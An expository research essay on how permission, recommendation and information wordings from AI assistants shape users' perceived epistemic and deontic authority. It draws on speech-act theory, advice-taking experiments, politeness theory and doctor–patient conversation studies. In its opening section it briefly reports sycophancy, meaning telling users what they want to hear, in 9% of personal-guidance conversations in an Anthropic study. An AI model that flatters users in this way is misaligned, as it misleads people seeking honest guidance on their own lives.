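# How permission, recommendation and information phrasings shift an AI assistant's perceived authority

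## The three phrasings and the two kinds of authority

People sometimes ask AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, what they should do in their own lives. An assistant can answer "Should I skip my cousin's wedding?" by giving permission ("it's okay to skip it"), making a recommendation ("I'd skip it") or providing information ("here is what the trip would cost"). All three replies could reflect the same view, but they may differ in how much authority the user thinks the assistant has and how readily the user lets its answer settle the decision. Philosophers of language, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied part of this question, but few have studied the wording by itself.

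Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often such questions come up. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found that in about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The classifier left out requests for facts and for general opinions, so these users wanted a view on their own case, and a reply that only informs does not give them what they asked for. Claude's users are not a representative sample, and the classifier can make mistakes. The study also concentrated on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which it found in 9% of the guidance conversations, and did not sort Claude's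 answers by phrasing.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose the wedding is abroad, getting there would cost the user a month's rent, and the two cousins have not spoken in years. Suppose also that the assistant, on balance, comes down slightly in favour of skipping. It could put that view in any of these ways:

- Permission: "It's okay to skip it."
- Mild recommendation: "I'd probably skip it."
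- Directive: "You need to skip this one."
- List of options: "You could go, you could skip it and send a gift, or you could visit your cousin later in the year."
- Plain information: "The trip would cost about a month of your rent. Hosts usually want a firm answer before they confirm numbers with the caterer."

The permission presents skipping as acceptable without ranking it above going, so the assistant could add "and it's okay to go" without contradicting itself. It also implies that the user might have needed permission to miss the wedding, which may not have occurred to them before. The mild recommendation ranks skipping above going. "I'd" describes what the speaker would do in the user's place and "probably" expresses doubt, but the sentence leaves open whether going would be a mistake or merely second best. The directive drops the doubt, which is odd when the underlying view was a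 close call, and rules out going. It may also provoke reactance, the motive to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

The list gives the user more options, since they may not have thought of visiting later, but it doesn't rank them. The plain information doesn't list options at all, but it can still favour one. A reply that leads with the cost of the trip and never mentions the cousin's feelings leans towards staying home, even if it only states facts.

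"It's okay to" is the most ambiguous of these wordings. One user hears permission. Another, who decided weeks ago and feels guilty about it, hears reassurance. It can also sound like a moral judgment that missing the wedding wrongs nobody. These are different claims, and a user who hears a moral judgment may well object to it, unlike one who hears reassurance.

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as permitting, advising or informing. The words alone do not determine which act it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The entry also separates speech acts from their effects. A speaker can promise or assert something simply by openly meaning to, but convincing someone takes more than that. So recommending that the user skip the wedding is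 a speech act, while getting the user to go along is an effect that may not follow.

It helps to name the wording separately from the speech act, because experimenters can control the wording but have much less control over which speech act a participant takes it to be. A *permission phrasing* presents an option as allowed or all right ("you can", "it's okay to"). A *recommendation phrasing* favours one option ("I'd take the job", "you should take the job"), and *directive wording* ("you must", "you need to") is its most forceful form. An *information phrasing* states facts or lists options without favouring one.

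Experimenters also have to watch what else changes along with the phrasing. In the wedding example, only the information reply mentions money, only the mild recommendation uses "I", and the directive sounds more certain than the other replies. If people shown the directive were more inclined to stay home than people shown the information, the forceful wording could be responsible, but so could the disclosure of a view or the absence of facts to think about. A cleaner comparison would give everyone the same facts and vary only the last sentence.

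### Knowing more and having a say

The logician Józef Maria Bocheński divided authority into two kinds. *Epistemic authority* is standing to be believed because one knows more, as a teacher has with students. *Deontic authority* is standing to decide what another person may or must do, as an employer has with employees. A person can have one kind without the other. In Bocheński's example, a lieutenant who is highly skilled in military science serves under a rather ignorant major. The lieutenant has to accept the major's order as binding, but he doesn't have to accept that it makes tactical sense.

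On this account, authority always holds for somebody and over some domain. A person has epistemic authority for you on a subject if you generally accept what they assert about it, and deontic authority for you if you accept that you should do what they tell you to. People can believe someone who knows little and disbelieve an expert, so epistemic authority is different from expertise. Deontic authority is likewise different from a real right to command. An AI assistant's *perceived authority* is the epistemic or deontic authority that a user takes it to have, whether or not it has it.

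A user can grant an assistant one kind of authority and refuse it the other. Someone may think an assistant knows a lot about etiquette, air fares and how family rifts tend to heal, but has no right to decide who goes to a wedding. The reverse is probably rarer, but a user who has told the assistant to hold them to a savings plan might treat its "no" as binding while believing it understands nothing about their family.

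There is some evidence that people draw a distinction like this. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) introduced 121 participants to three AI advisors and then described six tasks, including making an apology, allocating a charity donation and screening job candidates. For each task, participants picked which advisor, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act on their behalf. They were more willing to consult an advisor than to let one act, answering "none of them" 12% of the time for consulting and 38% for acting. The choices were hypothetical, however, and letting an assistant send an apology is not quite the same as letting it decide whether one owes an apology. A person might accept the assistant's judgment that they should apologize and still want to write the message themselves.

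### Trust, reliance and deference

Writing on AI advice tends to confuse trust with reliance. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes this definition as the dominant one. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice, for whatever reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person can have either without the other. For example, someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

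*Deference* concerns the reason for acting. In the strict sense, to defer is to let another's judgement replace one's own rather than weigh it as one reason among others. If the assistant remarks that the trip costs a month's rent, and the user thinks this over and stays home, the user has relied on the assistant without deferring to it. The user defers if they stay home because the assistant said so. A user can also defer without relying on the assistant, by accepting its verdict that they ought to go but then being unable to face going.

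Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use "deference" more widely to include partial deference, where the bare fact that an advisor recommended something counts heavily alongside a person's other reasons. They contrast believing a physicist about exotic states of matter, which hardly anyone can check, with listening to a friend who points out something you can see for yourself, that a downhill mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat, paved commute.

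Their first experiment found that more trusted advice was not noticeably more influential. They gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to attend a birthday party or go to a favourite band's concert instead. Each came with four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, that argued for the selfish or the unselfish option. Half the participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People rated the philosopher as the more reliable moral advisor, at 57.6 on a 100-point scale against 51.1, but the advice shifted their answers about equally under either label.

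In a later experiment with 663 people, the same researchers tried to separate deference to an AI from persuasion by its reasons. One dilemma concerned a laptop that the owner had promised to an uncle for $200 and could sell online for $300. Participants answered, read an AI's recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. The recommendation came with good reasons, absurd ones (the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated), or a neutral restatement of the dilemma as padding. Good reasons moved people toward the selfish option no more than padding did, while absurd reasons moved them away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer as long as the advice looks good enough. That reading is fair but perhaps not the only one, because the padding repeated that the online offer was $100 higher. This is the main reason for the selfish choice, so participants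 may have supplied the argument themselves. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of phrasing, since every version recommended an option and none merely permitted the sale or laid out the options.

### How researchers measure deference

Most experiments measure reliance and infer perceived authority from it. The simplest method is to count how often people follow the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study in which participants made 50 predictions with AI help, used two such counts. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a participant changed an initial answer to match the AI's. The agreement fraction can overstate the AI's influence because it includes people who had already chosen the same answer. The switch fraction avoids this problem but requires asking for an answer before giving the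 advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did.

Another method is to ask people to rate the advisor or their own freedom. *More Isn't Always Better*, for instance, asked participants whether the AI had pressured them or seemed pushy. Ratings capture experiences that a count of switches misses, but they can differ from what people then do, as the philosopher with the doctorate shows.

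Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual statistic is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a participant first estimates 100, the advisor says 140, and the participant settles on 120. The participant has moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated such cases as missing and set the few weights below 0 or above 1 to the nearer of those two values, which is common practice.

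People generally favour their own opinion over an advisor's. Yaniv (2004) found this in an early set of experiments, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, and Love and colleagues give 0.3 as a typical mean weight on advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.38 for one of the AI systems that advised participants on numerical forecasts. A mean of 0.3 doesn't necessarily reflect compromise, because someone who ignores the advisor 70% of the time and copies it exactly the other 30% has the same average. This matters for the study of deference, since copying looks much more like replacing one's own judgement than compromising does.

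In the tasks that produce these figures, people estimate numbers such as the year the Suez Canal opened or, in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, the flight distance between two cities. A decision about whether to go to a wedding isn't a number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that weight of advice, unlike a count of acceptances or switches, works for answers on a continuous scale. An experimenter can always supply a scale, as Landes and colleagues did with a slider that ran from the selfish option to the unselfish one. A slider records how far a person moves, but the formula also needs a position for the advice, and it is hard to say where "it's okay to skip it" belongs on a line from "go" to "skip". "I'd probably skip it" belongs somewhere past the middle, while a list of options has no position at all. Researchers therefore can't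 use weight of advice to compare the three phrasings directly, and have to use the raw movement of the slider or the choice itself.

Raees and Papangelis add that most measures of over-reliance on AI assume a fixed right answer, which generative AI output often lacks. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and there may be no fact that makes advice about the wedding wrong.

The usual measures rarely include perceived authority. Raees and Papangelis found that the most common ratings cover confidence, trust, mental demand, usefulness and how well people understood the advice. A direct measure would need at least two questions: whether the assistant knows more than the user about the matter, and whether its answer ought to settle what the user does. Without them, researchers have to infer perceived authority from behaviour, which has many causes. Some people in Anthropic's sample told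 Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If they followed its advice, a switch fraction would count them together with users who think it has the right to tell them what to do.

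## What a speaker claims by permitting, advising or informing

Permitting, advising and informing each succeed only under certain conditions, and a speaker who does one of them acts as though its conditions are met. Someone who gives permission acts as though the matter were theirs to decide. Someone who advises or informs claims less. If users notice these claims, even without thinking about them, wording alone could change how much authority they think an assistant has.

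### What each act requires

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin put ordering, permitting and advising into one class, which he called *exercitives*. An exercitive is a decision that something is to be so, or advocacy that it should be, not a judgement that it is so. Because permissions also commit the speaker, he wondered whether they belonged with promises instead. A parent who says "you can stay out until midnight" can hardly punish the child for coming home at half past eleven. Austin listed informing separately, with stating and reporting.

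Many of these acts work only if the right person performs them. In one of Austin's examples, a man smashes the bottle against a new ship and announces that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*, but the ship doesn't get the name because nobody had chosen him to do this. Austin called this a *misfire*. He distinguished it from an abuse, such as an insincere promise, where the speaker does promise but shouldn't have. "I give you this" also misfires if the thing isn't the speaker's to give. Permission seems to work the same way, since a neighbour can't permit you to borrow somebody else's car.

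The American philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), complained that Austin's classes overlapped and had no consistent principle behind them. He sorted speech acts mainly by their purpose and their *direction of fit*, which he explained with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes, so they finish with identical lists. If the man has picked up pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct a mistaken entry by changing the word, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list. *Assertives*, which Searle first called "representatives", are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world. *Directives* are attempts to get the hearer to do something, so the world is supposed to match them, as it is with the shopper's list.

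Informing is assertive. On Searle's account, advising can be assertive (telling people that something is the case, where this bears on their interests) or directive (telling them to do something about it). "Suggest" and "insist" mark different strengths of the same act, so "I'd probably skip it" could be a gentle directive and "you need to skip this one" a forceful one. Searle listed "permit" among the directives because of its grammar, but conceded that giving permission removes an existing restriction and isn't strictly an attempt to get anyone to do anything.

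Permitting requires a restriction and the power to lift it. Advising requires only a view of what would be good for the hearer, and informing requires knowledge of the facts. Someone who gives foolish advice has still advised, and someone who gets the train times wrong has still made a statement, but someone who tries to permit something they have no power over hasn't given permission.

A speaker's power can come from rank or from force. Searle pointed out that a general who asks a private to clean the room has probably given an order, while a private who asks the general has at most made a request. He also noted that an armed robber can give orders because he has a gun. An AI assistant has neither rank nor force, so if users treat its words as more than a suggestion, its status must come from something else.

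### Command, counsel and replaced reasons

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes noted that "Do this" can be a command or counsel, and that hearers have to consider who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. A commander gives no reason beyond his own will, while a counsellor argues from the benefit to the person he is advising. Hobbes inferred that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. But if the hearer has promised to follow the counsel, he held, it becomes a command. A user who asks an assistant to hold them to a savings plan has made something close to that promise.

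Hobbes didn't think wording was a reliable guide. He called counsel "vehemently pressed" exhortation, and took the vehemence as a sign that the speaker was serving his own ends. But he thought people with a right to command should sometimes phrase their orders as advice, out of humanity, when the work was unpleasant. Politeness theory covers that motive in much more detail.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz focused on the hearer's reasons, where Hobbes had focused on the speaker's. On Raz's account, an authority's directive is meant to replace some of the reasons the hearer would otherwise weigh, rather than be added to them. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons they have been arguing about, but once she has ruled, neither can reopen the case by citing those reasons again. If they could, there would be little point in going to arbitration.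 Deference in the strict sense means letting an authority's directive replace one's own reasons in this way.

Raz thought that authority is normally legitimate when people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to judge for themselves. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Whom to marry is an obvious candidate for this exception, though what time to have supper probably isn't.

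On this account, a command gives the hearer a reason to act, whereas permission removes a reason not to. A user who is told they may eat late could therefore defer completely to the assistant and still not eat, and an experiment that measured only whether users ate would miss that deference.

Advice may not call for deference. Habgood-Coote's draft paper *Thinking Together* criticises the deference model, on which a wise adviser answers an ignorant advisee who is expected to defer. Plenty of ordinary advising happens between people who know about equally much, and some of it consists of asking questions. Habgood-Coote proposes that to advise is to think through someone's problem as if it were shared, while leaving the decision to them. In one example, Hannah writes a marathon training plan for Tariq, who decides to follow it. When she then starts ringing him early in the morning to get him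 out of bed and dropping off the meals on the plan, she is no longer just advising, and he can tell her to back off. If this account is right, a recommendation needn't claim superior knowledge, although many do.

### How a permission changes what is permissible

David Lewis (1975), in *A Problem about Permission*, studied permission with an invented game. A master gives commands and permissions, a slave tries to comply, and a bystander called the Kibitzer looks on. At any moment some of the slave's possible futures are permissible and others are not. Lewis called the permissible ones the *sphere of permissibility*. When the master tells the slave to carry rocks on Friday, every future in which he doesn't carry them drops out. If P is the old sphere and A is the set of futures in which the slave does what the master said, the new sphere P′ is their overlap:

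P′ = P ∩ A

Permission enlarges the sphere, so one might expect the new sphere to be P ∪ A, where A now contains every future in which the slave does what the master has permitted. That would be too generous. Suppose the slave has orders to carry rocks all week, and on Thursday the master tells him that he may take Friday off. A includes futures in which he takes Saturday off as well, and futures in which he spends Friday drinking the master's wine. The master has presumably permitted neither. The new sphere keeps everything in P and adds some part of A, with at least one possible way of taking Friday off:

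P ⊆ P′ ⊆ P ∪ A

The problem in Lewis's title is which part to add to what is permitted. He considered five answers and found that none gave a definite general rule. One appealed to the purposes behind the master's orders. Lewis replied that a slave who knew those purposes could act on them and wouldn't need permission, while a slave who didn't know them couldn't work out how far the permission went. Permission could still be useful to a slave who knew just enough to interpret it but too little to do without it, though Lewis doubted that the game depended on such a delicate balance.

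An assistant that tells a user "you can eat after eight" leaves the same gap, because the permission might cover a yoghurt or a large takeaway, tonight or every night. A user who knows why eating late was a worry can probably tell what it covers, but had less need to ask.

In Lewis's game, the same sentence can grant a holiday or report one. If the master tells the slave "The slave may do no work tomorrow", he grants the holiday. If he says it to the Kibitzer, he is only describing the rules. If the Kibitzer says it to the slave, he is also giving information, which could be false. The sentence means the same thing in all three cases. For an assistant, what matters is whether users hear it as granting permission, like the master, or reporting it, like the Kibitzer.

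Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, fitted permission into a more general account of conversation. A conversation has something like a baseball score, made up of what the speakers take for granted, what is permissible and so on. Unlike a baseball score, it often adjusts to make what is said acceptable. For example, "Even George could win" is acceptable only if everyone takes it for granted that George isn't a leading candidate. If they didn't already, they start to as soon as someone says it, unless somebody objects ("What do you mean, *even* George?"). Lewis called this *accommodation*. Within certain limits, what is permissible shifts in the same way to make the master's statements true.

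### Authority that nobody challenges

Lewis's game begins with one player already in control of the other. Both accept this, perhaps because of coercion, deference or a common purpose. Rae Langton and Ishani Maitra, both writing about hate speech, asked whether accommodation could give a speaker authority they didn't already have. They wanted to explain how people who hold no office can speak with authority when they rank others as inferior.

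Langton argued that people in a conversation can take a speaker's authority for granted. Someone who gives an order presupposes the authority to give it, and may acquire that authority if the hearers don't object. Langton used the term *blocking* for an objection that prevents this. Maitra gave the example of some friends who want to go hiking but never organise it until one of them starts assigning tasks. Nobody appointed him, but he ends up in charge because the others do as he says.

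Austin had already described someone on a desert island who says "Go and pick up wood". The hearer may obey or may answer "I don't take orders from you". A ship's captain, by contrast, already has the authority to give such an order. Austin considered the idea that the hearer must first have made the speaker an authority, perhaps tacitly, and he insisted that people can always reject a procedure, even one they have accepted before.

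The argument works better for deontic authority than for epistemic authority. Being in charge of a hike is largely a matter of others going along with you, so friends can make someone the organiser by going along with him, but they can't make him know the way. Accommodation can give a speaker perceived epistemic authority without giving him the knowledge. Even with deontic authority, silence is weak evidence of acceptance, because people also keep quiet when they are frightened or bored, or when they intend to ignore the speaker.

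### "Can I eat after eight?"

Suppose a user asks an assistant "Can I eat after eight?" and it replies "Yes, you can." Lewis treated "can" and "must" as relative to a background, which a speaker may spell out with a phrase such as "in view of what custom requires". Here nobody has spelled it out, and there are at least three possibilities:

- Ability: in view of how the user's body works, eating after eight is possible, or at any rate won't do any harm.
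- Report: in view of a rule that someone else has made, such as a surgeon's instructions for the night before an operation, the user is free to eat.
- Grant: in view of what the assistant allows, the user may eat.

The ability question is useful mainly as a question about harm, since nearly everyone is literally able to eat at nine. Whether eating then would do harm depends on facts, and so does the report, which the user could check against the surgeon's leaflet. "Are you sure?" is therefore a sensible response to either. It makes much less sense as a response to a grant of permission, where someone who disagreed would be more likely to say "Who asked you?" or "That isn't up to you."

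The user is already under some restriction when they type the question. They may have read that late meals cause weight gain, or have resolved to stop snacking. If they mean the question as a request for permission, they are asking the assistant to lift that restriction, and so treating the assistant as having the power to do so. In Langton's and Maitra's cases, the speaker claims authority and the hearers don't challenge it, whereas here the user offers the authority before the assistant replies. "May I" would make the offer clearer, though only transcripts could show whether people who type "can I" to an assistant mean anything different by it.

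"Yes, you can" leaves all three readings open, so it doesn't correct a user who was asking for permission. Blocking is normally the hearer's job, but here the assistant would have to do it, for instance by saying "That's your call, though a heavy meal late in the evening gives some people heartburn." If it doesn't, the user may thank it and ask whether a glass of wine would be all right too. Lewis observed that a phrase like "in view of custom" stays in force for later sentences until further notice. An unspoken background could persist in the same way, and the user asking about wine would then be taking for granted that the assistant's role is to grant permission.

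When the user hasn't asked for permission, however, an assistant that gives it is claiming authority on its own initiative. If a user only wants to know the price of a flight to the wedding and the assistant adds that it's okay not to go, the user may well object to that claim.

### An assistant with no standing

One objection is that an assistant has no authority over what people eat. On Austin's account, its permission should therefore misfire, and sensible users, who know it lacks that authority, will hear "Yes, you can" as a report.

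A permission that misfires can still end a user's hesitation, because perceived authority requires only *uptake*, that is, the user's taking the words as permission. Likewise, if the people on the dock believe that the ship is now the *Mr. Stalin*, they will call it that, whatever its owners think. It also isn't clear that the permission always misfires. The restriction may be the user's own resolution, which the user has the right to lift and could perhaps authorize the assistant to lift. Hobbes's promise to follow counsel would be an authorization of this kind. A user who asks "Can I?" once gives little evidence of such an authorization, but asking every night gives somewhat more.

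The idea that users will hear only a report is harder to dismiss. Hearers tend to choose a reading that makes sense, and people who look up "Can I freeze cooked rice?" on a food website don't thereby give it authority over what they do. Lewis's rule also holds only within limits that he did not specify. The argument from accommodation shows how an assistant could come to be perceived as having deontic authority, but not how often this happens.

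A more basic question is whether an assistant performs these acts at all. Searle holds that informing expresses a belief and directing expresses a desire. Bell observes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that testimony is usually defined as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack, and considers modelling them as if they were human testifiers. Users can listen to an assistant without settling this question, and if they hear "it's okay to skip it" as they would from a person, it can have the same effect on them.

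### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Recent philosophical work on AI and authority mostly concerns epistemic authority. Rico Hauswald has defended the idea of "artificial epistemic authorities". Hauswald favours a functional view, on which epistemic authority is chiefly a matter of being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and a system might be in that position without having beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, because expertise also takes understanding and intellectual abilities that the systems lack. Ferrario and colleagues think a person who uses such a system well may form a joint agent with it, and that this agent can be an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language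 models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they say.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as authority. A good doctor is reliable, understands medicine and has to answer for mistakes, so nobody needs to ask which of these makes the doctor an authority. An AI system may be reliable without understanding medicine or having to answer for mistakes. Reliability seems to be what matters when deciding whether to believe a scan reading, but accountability matters more if the reading turns out to be wrong. Users can still perceive authority in a system that has none of these three qualities.

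*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers a version of Raz's idea for beliefs, *AI preemptionism*, which holds that when an AI system is an epistemic authority, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view is based on track records. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the user answers 70% correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the assistant will be right in about four-fifths of those cases. A user who always follows the assistant will get 90% right, while one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree will get 80%.

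This argument depends heavily on the coin toss. People usually have some idea why they disagree, and if they know something the assistant doesn't, overruling it in those cases could take them above 90%. Lange therefore prefers a *total evidence* view, which treats the system's output as one reason among the user's others. On this view, users should defer unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons the system plausibly hasn't considered. This default to deference brings Lange's view closer to preemptionism than its name suggests.

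In personal matters, though, users nearly always have reasons that the assistant's answer doesn't reflect. It can't account for a tablet someone has to take with food at nine, or money the cousin with the wedding once lent them, unless they mention it. Lange also thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and finds the nearest candidates in specialised work such as medical imaging.

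### What to expect from each phrasing

If these accounts are right, permission phrasing should mainly affect perceived deontic authority. People who hear a permission should be more likely to report that the assistant has a say in what they do, and more likely to ask its permission for something else later. The effect should be largest among people who asked for permission and already felt bound by some rule. It should shrink when the assistant says which considerations it has in mind ("as far as your digestion goes, you can") or returns the decision to the user. People who never felt any restriction should be fairly indifferent to a permission, or puzzled by it.

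An assistant that mildly recommends something claims to have a view of what is good for the user, so the recommendation's influence should depend on whether users think the assistant is well informed and on their side. The recommendation shouldn't give the assistant more say over what the user does. Directive wording might, because users may take "you need to" as an order. Some would then go along with it, like the friends on the hiking trip, and others would refuse, like Austin's castaway. The theory doesn't predict which response is more common, so it is compatible with an experiment finding either greater compliance or greater resistance.

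A speaker who informs claims only knowledge. Users may defer to the assistant about the facts and still decide for themselves what to do. The slides for *Credible LLMs* (2025) similarly distinguish advice that aims to give potentially conclusive reasons for acting from advice that gives people reasons relevant to their own deliberation. But a fact can also answer a request for permission. If someone asks "Can I eat after eight?" and the assistant replies that a light supper rarely disturbs sleep, the reply sounds very much like a yes, and the user may take it as permission.

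An experiment therefore has to control the question as well as the reply. If participants read a permission in reply to "Can I eat after eight?" but information in reply to "What happens if I eat after eight?", any difference in perceived authority could come from the question. It would be better to pair each question with all three kinds of reply. If users hear "Yes, you can" as granting permission, it should make them more inclined to think that the assistant has a say in what they do, especially after "Can I?" If they hear it only as a report, it should not affect whether they think so.

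## Politeness and authority in recorded human conversation

People often phrase an order as advice. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed a theory of politeness, first published in 1978, that predicts when and how much speakers soften their words like this. Its predictions depend on the relationship between the two people and the size of the request. Researchers who record real conversations, many of them between doctors and patients, can check how hearers respond.

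### Why advice needs softening

Brown and Levinson start from *face*, an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman. *Negative face* is the wish to be unimpeded, and *positive face* is the wish to be approved of. Advice threatens negative face because it puts some pressure on the hearer to follow it. It can also threaten positive face by implying that the hearer has missed something obvious or is about to make a mistake. A user who has already booked a flight to a cousin's wedding may feel both threats when an assistant says "I'd skip it."

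Speakers can reduce the threat of the bluntest wording, "Skip it," in several ways. A speaker attending to positive face might say "You've always been good to your family, so nobody will hold it against you." One attending to negative face would hedge and leave a way out, and might say "You might want to think about skipping it, but it's up to you." A speaker can also hint, for example by saying that the trip costs a month's rent, and then claim to have been talking only about money if the user takes offense.

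How much softening to expect depends on the weight of the threat, which Brown and Levinson treat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5 and the scores are added. If a woman wants to suggest a throat lozenge to a close friend, the total might be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and she can simply say "Try one of these." If she thinks her boss should see a doctor about his drinking, the total might be 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and the theory predicts that she will hint or say nothing.

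Because the weight is a sum, a hearer can't infer the cause of the wording from the wording alone. A close friend might say "Skip it", but so might a superior or anyone who thinks the matter is minor. An assistant that says it could seem familiar or bossy, and the formula doesn't determine which. Other scholars have disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory holds in every culture.

Many managers are polite to their employees, although by this formula they have little reason to be. "Would you mind coming in on Saturday?" threatens the employee's face less than an order does, but the employee still knows that the manager sets the schedule. The manager has just as much authority, and it may be harder to resist because there is no order to refuse. Likewise, "It's okay to skip it" is pleasant to hear even when the speaker is claiming the right to decide.

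### Studying authority turn by turn

Conversation analysts record real talk, transcribe it down to the pauses and overlaps, and work out what each person is doing at each turn. *Generating the perception of choice* (Toerien, Reuber and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as treating talk as a way of performing social actions, rather than simply transferring information. Much of the evidence comes from how the other person replies. If a doctor mentions a remedy and the patient says "okay, I'll get some", the patient has taken the remark as advice. The same approach could show how users interpret an assistant's "Yes, you can". Replies are incomplete evidence, though, because people also say "okay" to advice they intend to ignore.

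Stevanovic and Peräkylä (2012), in *Deontic Authority in Interaction*, studied video recordings of church workplace meetings to see how colleagues put forward plans and how others answered. People who answer respond to both the plan and the speaker's assumption about who has the right to decide, and they can accept one while resisting the other. Suppose one colleague announces, "We'll open with the short hymn." Replying "Okay" accepts both the hymn and the speaker's right to decide on it. Replying "Yes, I think that would work" accepts the hymn but treats the announcement as a proposal that needed approval.

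*Deontic rights*, an encyclopedia entry on conversation analysis, distinguishes the right to control future action from the right to steer the conversation. Someone who makes a proposal claims a say in what happens and also gives the other person the job of deciding. Even "What would you like to do?" leaves the other person to decide, which they may not want to do.

### Five ways to recommend a medicine

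Stivers, Heritage and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Recommendations as Actions*, collected 697 recommendations of new medication from recorded primary care visits in Southern California and England. They sorted them into five actions:

| Action | Example | Share in US | Share in UK | How often patients resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" | 65% | 29% | 11% |
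| Suggestion | "You could try Claritin for that" | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| Proposal | "Why don't we put you on the plain Allegra" | 4% | 16% | 30% |
| Offer | "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer" | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Assertion | "Muscle relaxants are a very good choice in this type of pain" | 5% | 16% | About as often as suggestions |

Stivers and colleagues interpret a doctor's pronouncement as a claim to both epistemic and deontic authority. With a suggestion, the doctor still claims to know what would help but leaves the decision to the patient. With a proposal, the doctor shares the decision and usually signals some doubt about the diagnosis or the treatment. An offer presents the medicine as something the patient wants, even if the patient never brought it up. An assertion relies only on the doctor's knowledge, so the patient can treat it as a recommendation or just as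 information.

Stivers and colleagues put permission phrasings such as "you can take the Advil" in the same category, suggestions, as recommendation phrasings such as "I would get some twelve hour Sudafed". They consider "I would" a stronger endorsement than "you can try", because the doctor speaks as if in the patient's position. But they don't give separate resistance rates for the two, so we can't tell from the 13% figure whether patients treat them differently.

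Patients resisted suggestions about as rarely as pronouncements. Stivers and colleagues think this may be because the doctor keeps epistemic authority in both. If so, a doctor can let the patient decide without losing much influence, as long as the patient still believes the doctor knows best. Resistance was higher for proposals, where doctors also sounded unsure. It was equally high for offers, but a patient who says no when asked if they would like a painkiller is hardly defying the doctor.

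Politeness theory suggests another reason for caution. If doctors soften their words when they expect resistance, soft wording and resistance will go together even if the wording has no effect. There are signs of this in the recordings, where doctors tended to use assertions when a patient had already resisted something or wanted a different treatment. In one visit, a patient asked for amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The doctor refused because she only had a cold, then said a medication called Actifed would take care of her symptoms. Pronouncements were more common for acute illnesses, prescription drugs and treatments for infection, which patients may want however the doctor phrases it, as with an antibiotic for a painful urinary infection.

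Differences in illness and medication didn't explain why American doctors made so many more pronouncements. Stivers and colleagues suggest that American patients may be readier to accept prescriptions, or that English medical training puts more weight on sharing decisions. In both countries, patients generally acted as though they had a say. When a doctor told one woman he would start her on iron supplements, she replied "Right. Okay?", although he hadn't asked for her agreement. Doctors rarely wait for patients to accept a diagnosis, but when patients don't accept a treatment, doctors typically restate, justify or change it before ending the visit.

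How patients hear an assertion seems to depend on the setting. In primary care, they responded to 78% of assertions, which is one reason Stivers and colleagues counted assertions as recommendations. Toerien (2018), in *Deferring the decision point*, found that patients in British neurology clinics overwhelmingly treated assertions only as information, even though the neurologist had implied that the treatment would help. An information phrasing can therefore work as a recommendation for one audience but not for another.

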